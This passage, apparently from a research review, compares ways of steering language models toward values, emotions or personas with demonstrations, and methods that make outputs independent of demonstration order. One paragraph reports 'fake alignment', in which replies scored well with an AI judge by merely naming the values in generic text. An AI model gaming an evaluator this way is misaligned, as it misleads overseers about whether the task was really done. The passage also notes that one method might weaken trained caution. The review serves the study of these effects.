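In each of ten rounds, the target model answers 50 prompts under the current instruction. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rates how well each reply x expresses each value v_k, and the program computes

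β Σ log q(v_k | x) − log q(s | x).

Here q(v_k | x) is the rating for value k, q(s | x) measures how much the reply copies from a text that illustrates the values, and β sets the balance between the two. The logarithms penalise replies that rate low on any value. For two values, the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to log 0.25, but those of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to only log 0.09. The program then looks for an instruction that makes the highest-scoring replies more likely.

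GPT-4o rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies to 800 new prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. For Confucianism, the replies averaged 3.41 without steering, 3.62 with a handwritten instruction and demonstrations, and 3.79 with PICACO. For liberalism, the averages were 2.66, 3.03 and 3.14. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the handwritten prompt scored slightly higher than PICACO for both.

The handwritten prompt did badly on 72 prompts from another benchmark, which included new kinds of task such as creative writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.49 for Confucianism without steering, 2.65 with the handwritten prompt and 3.60 with PICACO. As in the IROTE results, a fixed set of demonstrations could help on familiar tasks and hurt on others.

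Jiang and colleagues also found that some replies scored highly for each value merely by naming it in generic text that barely addressed the question. They call this fake alignment, so they lowered the scores of irrelevant replies. Their main experiments don't test whether the finished instruction still works if someone paraphrases it or lists the four values in another order.

### Examples compared with changes inside the model

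Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) got a different result for examples versus descriptions in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, which compares prompting with activation steering and fine-tuning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to express emotions such as anger or pride, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in its free-text replies. The intended emotion appeared in 74.6% of replies with a plain instruction, 84.6% with an instruction and examples, 81.4% with a paragraph made by merging the same kind of examples, and 73.5% with fine-tuning.

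Activation steering could beat all of these, at 92.4%, but only with vectors so strong that the text's coherence fell from 4.7 to 1.7 out of 5. Adding a vector at just two middle layers gave 74.5% with a coherence of 3.9. Steering gave more control over the emotion's intensity, which rose smoothly as the vector's strength increased. Writing "slightly" or "intensely" in a prompt had a smaller effect.

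Here examples did slightly better than a description, but in the IROTE tests they did worse. The examples were of different kinds. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used short first-person accounts of feeling an emotion, with an instruction that named it. These accounts are closer to IROTE's self-reflections than to questionnaire items. When steering values, a respondent's explanation of an opinion might therefore carry over to new tasks better than the bare answer "Agree". This is a guess, but a survey with open-ended questions would be enough to test it.

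Examples produced a larger difference between introverted and extraverted versions of the model than other kinds of prompt did. But when the model described what it would do in everyday situations, nearly all of the extraverted version's answers received the maximum score of 5. Activation steering at a few layers matched or exceeded the best prompt on these situations and on writing style. Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but less well on the situations and writing style.

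Order effects are hard to see when scores are at the end of a scale, so this version would probably look very stable if someone reordered its examples. It would also be a bad imitation of anyone who is only fairly outgoing.

### Choosing the order that gives the wanted answer

In value steering, unlike with film reviews, an experimenter who searches for an order can end up choosing the answer instead of discovering it. For example, they could try all 24 orders of the invented respondent's answers and keep one that makes the model agree with the statement on jobs. If the respondent were real, the prompt would still contain only that person's true answers, so a reader would have no reason to be suspicious.

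The same thing can happen by accident when an experimenter picks the order with the highest score. Suppose that a model learns nothing from the demonstrations and matches a respondent on each of 20 yes-or-no questions with probability 0.5, independently in each order. A single order would match 10 answers on average. The best of 24 orders would match about 14, so the experimenter could report 71% agreement from a prompt that doesn't steer the model. With 250 questions, the best of 24 would reach only about 56%, but individual respondents rarely answer that many.

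The experimenter can fix this with held-out questions, dividing the respondent's answers into one group for the demonstrations, one for choosing the order and one for the final score. In the example, the chosen order's score would fall back to about 50% on the last group. Li and colleagues, Batorski and Swoboda, and Jiang and colleagues keep their final test questions separate in this way. Bai and colleagues go further by testing on different questionnaires.

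One person's answers may be too few to divide into demonstrations, questions for choosing an order, and questions for testing it. Sorensen and colleagues used at most 21 answers per respondent, which might leave five demonstrations and eight questions for each of the other two groups. It would be better to pool respondents. An experimenter could use some of them to choose a general rule, such as putting the answer most relevant to the question last, and test the rule on the others. A general rule is also more useful because it can apply to new users, unlike an order found for one person's list.

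Held-out questions don't help when the target is invented. If a developer writes demonstrations for an "agreeable" persona and a second model judges the replies, new questions will show whether the replies still score well with that judge. The replies that merely named the values scored well on many of them, and more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. A different judge, human raters or a comparison with a real person's behaviour would be a stronger check.

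They also can't settle a question that the respondent never answered, and predicting such answers is often the reason for steering a model. An order that did well on other questions may still do badly on this one. Reporting the answer under several orders fixed in advance is more informative in that case. If the probability of "Agree" ranges from 0.48 to 0.65, as it did in the recency-weighted example, a reader can see that the demonstrations don't determine the answer.

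## Tests of remedies in training and architecture

Averaging over orders multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and searching for a good order requires labelled questions. Developers who control the model can also change how it processes demonstrations so that their order cannot affect the output, or train it to give the same answer in every order. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the model may still change its answer to a particular question when the order changes.

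### Treating the demonstrations as a set

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes Set-Based Prompting, which guarantees, without retraining, that the order of demonstrations does not affect the model's output. The method prevents demonstrations from attending to one another and starts them all from the same position number.

Take a prompt with an instruction of 10 tokens and three demonstrations, A, B and C, of 12, 9 and 15 tokens. In an ordinary prompt, A starts at position 11, B at 23, C at 32 and the question at 47. Under Set-Based Prompting, A, B and C all start at position 11, and the question starts at 26, just after the end of the longest demonstration. Invariance then follows layer by layer:

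1. The instruction comes first, so its vectors never depend on the demonstrations.
2. The vectors of A depend only on the instruction, A's own words and their position numbers. Moving A from first place to third changes none of these, and the same is true of B and C.
3. Each token of the question takes a weighted average over the instruction, the three demonstrations and the earlier part of the question. The weights depend on vectors and position numbers that are the same in every order, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.
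4. The other parts of the layer process each token separately, so the next layer starts from the same vectors and the argument repeats.

The output is therefore the same in all six orders. This does not contradict the proof that a causal model cannot undo a shuffle, because the model never has to sort the demonstrations.

Most of the tests shuffled answer choices rather than demonstrations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran several models on MMLU with all 24 orders of the four choices and compared the results with Set-Based Prompting. With Set-Based Prompting, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their 24 ordinary scores, but Llama 3 scored as low as it did with its worst order.

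One test of Set-Based Prompting did use demonstrations. The model saw four statements about finance labelled positive or negative, three with one label and one with the other, and had to classify a fifth. The statement with the minority label came either first or last. Set-Based Prompting often scored higher than the ordinary model, even when the ordinary model got credit for a question if either order gave the right answer. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two orders of one sentiment task.

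McIlroy-Young and colleagues also gave models a question and ten documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy tended to be best when they split the documents into a few parallel groups instead of processing all ten separately. They suggest that separating the documents reduces order effects but makes the input less like the model's training data. Grouping is a compromise, since order still matters within each group.

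The method also made instruction-tuned models behave more like base models, for example by giving wordier answers. This could help with personas, because Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning often weakens steering. It could also weaken the caution that developers trained into the model. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

### Fine-tuning a model to read sets

Egressy and Stühmer make similar changes and then fine-tune the model so it can adapt to the unfamiliar input. Their Set-LLM also removes the causal mask within the prompt, so tokens can attend to later text as well as earlier text. It blocks attention only between different members of the same set.

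This lets information pass between the demonstrations indirectly, through the question. In one layer, information from A, B and C can reach the question's tokens. In the next layer, A's tokens can take in information about B and C from the question. All three demonstrations are treated alike, so this does not restore an order.

The remaining block on attention keeps each answer with its statement. Suppose a respondent agrees with one statement and disagrees with another that has the same number of tokens. "Agree" and "Disagree" then have the same position number. If every token could attend to every other, the model would receive exactly the same information if the two answers were swapped. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2B scored 51.3% with shared position numbers alone and 57.8% when Egressy and Stühmer added the block.

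An ordinary Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on the same task, averaged 55.2% accuracy across the orders of the answer choices, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures. In a larger comparison across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases, so guaranteeing the same answer in every order usually came with a small gain in accuracy. These tests all used answer choices, so they show that the design can work but not how it would handle a list of someone's opinions.

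The guarantee also depends on numerical precision. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these differences can build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained in 16-bit precision but evaluated in 32-bit, where they observed no inconsistencies. The higher precision makes each run slower.

### Averaging inside the model

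Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, avoid putting the demonstrations in the same prompt at all:

1. For each demonstration, run a separate 1-shot prompt containing that demonstration and the question.
2. At a chosen layer, take the output of attention at the last token of each prompt, and average these vectors.
3. Run the question with no demonstrations, replace the corresponding vector at that layer with the average, and let the model finish.

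The average is the same in every order, so the prediction is too. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for each task and model by testing the options on a validation set, which had 300 labelled questions for the classification tasks. The table gives accuracy with four demonstrations, averaged over ten sets.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, Batch-ICL | Llama-2-13B, ordinary | Llama-2-13B, Batch-ICL |
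|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 54.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 40.5 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Batch-ICL did better in every row, but often against a very weak baseline. Guessing would score about 25% on AG News and 50% on the other tasks. The largest gain, on MRPC, may not reflect better understanding, because about two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases and a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%. On English-to-French translation, Batch-ICL scored slightly lower than the ordinary method.

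Zhang and colleagues also compared Batch-ICL with every order of two to five film reviews. It beat 60% to 90% of the orders, depending on the model and the number of reviews. A randomly chosen order would therefore usually do worse than Batch-ICL on that task, although a good order can still do better.

A variant lets the demonstrations interact by feeding the averaged vector back into each separate prompt at the next layer, then averaging again. With four demonstrations, three of these extra rounds raised the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews from 58.8% to 62.1%, but made almost no difference to the larger model. These figures are upper limits on what a user would get, because Zhang and colleagues used the best layer for each question, which nobody can know without the right answer.

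Averaging loses the number of demonstrations, which is a drawback for steering because a persona that the model rarely adopts may need the combined evidence of many answers. In the Bayesian account, evidence accumulates, so the invented respondent's four answers (+2, +2, −1 and −1 on the base-2 scale) add up to +2 and give the religious communitarian a probability of 0.80. Their average is only +0.5, which gives 0.59. Twenty answers of +0.5 each would still average +0.5, although together they should be almost conclusive. The vectors inside a model are not simply log odds, so the comparison is only approximate.

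More demonstrations can still help by making the average less noisy. On AG News, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 29.3% with four demonstrations to 39.4% with 20, then fell to 33.3% with 70. The larger model improved throughout, from 31.4% to 39.1%.

### Letting examples inform one another

In an ordinary prompt, later demonstrations can draw on earlier ones, which may help the model work out what they have in common. Isolating the demonstrations removes this help. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, try to keep it with a method called InvICL, which puts every demonstration in the prompt twice. With three demonstrations:

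1. The model processes the first copies of A, B and C separately.
2. The second copy of A draws on the first copies of B and C. The second copy of B draws on the first copies of A and C, and the second copy of C on those of A and B.
3. The question draws on the three second copies.

Position numbers restart at each demonstration, and each demonstration has the same set of other demonstrations whatever their order, so the prediction cannot depend on how they are arranged.

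The second copy of A does not attend to the first, which contains A's answer, so the model can learn to predict that answer from B and C instead of looking it up. Fang and colleagues need two copies of the list because, as they prove, no rule about which demonstrations attend to which can be invariant to order, share information between demonstrations and hide each answer in this way all at once within a single copy.

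They tested the method on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, after fine-tuning it separately for each design. The table shows accuracy with eight demonstrations, averaged over seven combinations of training and test tasks.

| How the model processes the demonstrations | All test tasks | Test tasks from unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal attention | 41.9 | 43.6 |
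| Each demonstration alone | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| Every demonstration attends to every other | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Batch-ICL | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

Across all tasks, InvICL beat the ordinary model by only half a point, less than the variation between runs. In unfamiliar domains it gained 4.8 points, though two of the seven combinations account for nearly three quarters of that gain. It took about as long to run as the ordinary model.

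The design that processes each demonstration alone is almost the same as Set-Based Prompting. Its losses of 3.8 points on all tasks and 1.6 in unfamiliar domains are therefore the best available estimate of how much isolation lowers scores when the prompt contains demonstrations. A larger model might lose less, or more if it makes better use of the connections between examples.

Batch-ICL's poor result conflicts with the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported, possibly because the two studies chose the layer differently. Zhang and colleagues picked it separately for each task and model, and found that the method does not work in early layers. Fang and colleagues always used the fifteenth layer, which may have been too early for some tasks. It would be unwise to count on an improvement from Batch-ICL until someone repeats the comparison, choosing the layer as Zhang and colleagues did.

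### Attention or position numbers?

Chlon and colleagues concluded that position encoding causes order sensitivity, partly because restarting the position numbering at each demonstration removed most of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments with invariant designs suggest that attention is the more likely cause.

Fang and colleagues measured how often randomly reordering the demonstrations changed GPT-2 Large's prediction. The rate was 25% for the ordinary model, 30% when they only restarted the position numbers, 10% when they only changed the attention, and zero when they did both. McIlroy-Young and colleagues likewise found that changing only the attention reduced the effect of reversing the answer choices much more than changing only the numbering, although the size of the difference varied by model.

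Removing position numbers completely doesn't eliminate sensitivity to order either. When Egressy and Stühmer did this to Gemma 2B and kept causal attention, the fine-tuned model lost accuracy. It averaged 35.7% on ARC-Challenge and answered only 14.8% of questions correctly in every order.

These studies measured different things on different models, so the relative importance of the two causes may vary. A causal model needs both changes to provide a guarantee, whichever cause is larger.

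### Training for consistency

A developer can also leave the architecture alone and train the model to respond similarly to different orders. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* does this with a method called InfoAC. InfoAC trains the model to represent a demonstration in first place more as an unchanged copy of the model represents it in last place, where the demonstration can draw on all the others. A second part of the training compares the final vectors h_1 to h_m, from which the model predicts its answer under m different orders. It minimises

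Σ (1 − cos(h_i, h̄)),

where h̄ is their average and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The researchers tested each question with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. They took the answer that most orders gave, and among the questions where this was correct, they counted those that at least one order got wrong. Here are the results for the chat version of Llama-2-7B:

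| Task | Affected by order, before | Affected by order, after | Majority-vote accuracy, before | Majority-vote accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 56.6% | 15.9% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
| Duplicate questions | 74.9% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| Next term of a sequence | 37.9% | 17.4% | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| Rounding numbers | 35.3% | 9.9% | 20.5% | 20.8% |

Training sharply reduced order sensitivity and hardly changed accuracy. The effect partly carried over to longer prompts. With 50 film reviews instead of ten, the share of correctly answered questions that were vulnerable to a bad order fell from 64.3% before training to 38.5% after it.

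A model that ignored the demonstrations would score a perfect zero on the consistency formula, because it would produce the same final vector in every order. The stable accuracy in the table suggests that this did not seriously hurt the model's performance on these tasks, but the model can partly do sentiment and arithmetic without examples. Predicting an individual's opinions depends on examples much more, so anyone who tries InfoAC on values should check that the answers still change when the examples come from a different respondent.

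InfoAC would suit surveys in one respect, because it does not require correct answers. A developer could use it to train a model on questions that a respondent never answered.

*PEARL* (2025) trains against the worst order instead of random orders, which could give a different result. Suppose one model gives a respondent's real answer a probability of 0.9 in 23 of 24 orders and 0.1 in the other, while a second model always gives it 0.8. The average log loss is 0.197 for the first model and 0.223 for the second, so training on random orders would favour the first. In the worst order, their losses are 2.30 and 0.223, so training against that order would favour the second, whose predictions are slightly worse in most orders but never very bad. Unlike InfoAC, this calculation requires the respondent's real answer.

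### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, is the only method here with results on real people's values. Each training text describes a task, then gives examples from a single source, such as one person's survey answers. The method shuffles the examples and trains the model to predict each answer, but not the questions, from the description and the earlier answers. It omits the description from a fifth of the texts, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

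The shuffling should discourage recency bias. Every answer is equally likely to come last, so a model that gave the last one extra weight would make worse predictions on average. But the model still has causal attention and ordinary position numbers, and the shuffling does not guarantee that it will learn exact invariance to order.

The method is a response to a problem with instruction tuning, which can make models less accurate at tasks such as predicting a person's opinions or preferences from earlier ones. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on such tasks. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (These counts add up to 75, not 76.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task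 close to the goal of instruction tuning.

The prompt format probably does not explain the losses, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats for each instruction-tuned model and reported the best. The models also kept their general ability to use examples. On ordinary capability tests, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may create strong expectations that examples cannot easily override, or teach models to look for a single right answer.

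They then trained the three base models with Spectrum Tuning and tested them on sources that were not in the training data, including individual respondents to the World Values Survey. The results average over prompts with between one and 21 of a person's earlier answers:

| Model | Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Log loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
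| | Accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Log loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| | Accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| | Accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

The geometric mean probability that Gemma gave to a person's real answer, calculated from the log loss, was about 22% for the base model, 1.7% for the instruction-tuned model and 26% for the Spectrum-tuned model. Yet the three versions chose the right answer almost equally often. The instruction-tuned model's main fault was overconfidence, since it gave very low probabilities to answers that people chose.

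How much Spectrum Tuning helps therefore depends on the purpose. Accuracy when taking the most likely answer rises by half a point with Gemma and 3.2 points with Qwen, but the gains are much larger for measuring the model's confidence or averaging its probabilities across orders. However, on standard tests of general ability, models trained with Spectrum Tuning performed about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones.

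The main results cover loss, accuracy and calibration, but not how often the model's answer changes when the same person's answers appear in a different order. The ablations separately vary the training data, the starting weights and which tokens count towards the loss, but they do not include training without the shuffle. Spectrum Tuning plausibly makes models less sensitive to order, but these experiments do not test that.

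A flip rate could be misleading because a less overconfident model may switch its top answer after a smaller shift in its probabilities. Spectrum Tuning could therefore make the evidence count more equally in every order and still increase the number of flips. A fairer test would compare the whole distribution of answers between orders, along with the loss on the respondent's real answers.

An invariant architecture and this kind of training data could also work together. InvICL lets a model predict each answer from all the others, which suits a respondent with 21 known answers well. No one appears to have published a test of the combination.

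### What remains when order no longer matters

Making a model completely insensitive to the order of demonstrations would remove only part of the uncertainty in a steered score. In the invented example from the section on questionnaires, the score from a single prompt had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, which combined standard deviations of 6 from the choice of demonstrations, 5 from their order and 3 from chance. Without the order effect, it would still be √(36 + 9) ≈ 6.7 points. Using five different answers from the same person as demonstrations could still noticeably change the imitation.

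The invariant methods treat the demonstrations alike, but labels, punctuation and the wording of the instruction would still affect the model's output. The order of options within each demonstration would also matter unless the developer treated the options as another set, nested inside the set of demonstrations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it.

Invariance to order can discard useful information in a conversation or a series of interviews, because a later opinion may replace an earlier one. Set-Based Prompting lets the developer choose which parts of a prompt to treat as unordered, so it could remove the effect of order within a questionnaire and leave the surrounding conversation in order. For yearly interviews, writing the date in each demonstration would preserve the sequence in the text. The model would then have to learn from the dates that newer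 answers deserve more weight, and it may not do so reliably.

Most users cannot apply any of these remedies. Set-Based Prompting needs control over attention and position numbers, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each family of models. Batch-ICL needs access to the vectors inside the model, and the training methods need its weights. Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that companies often restrict access to their base models. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model still has to try the examples in several orders and compare the answers.
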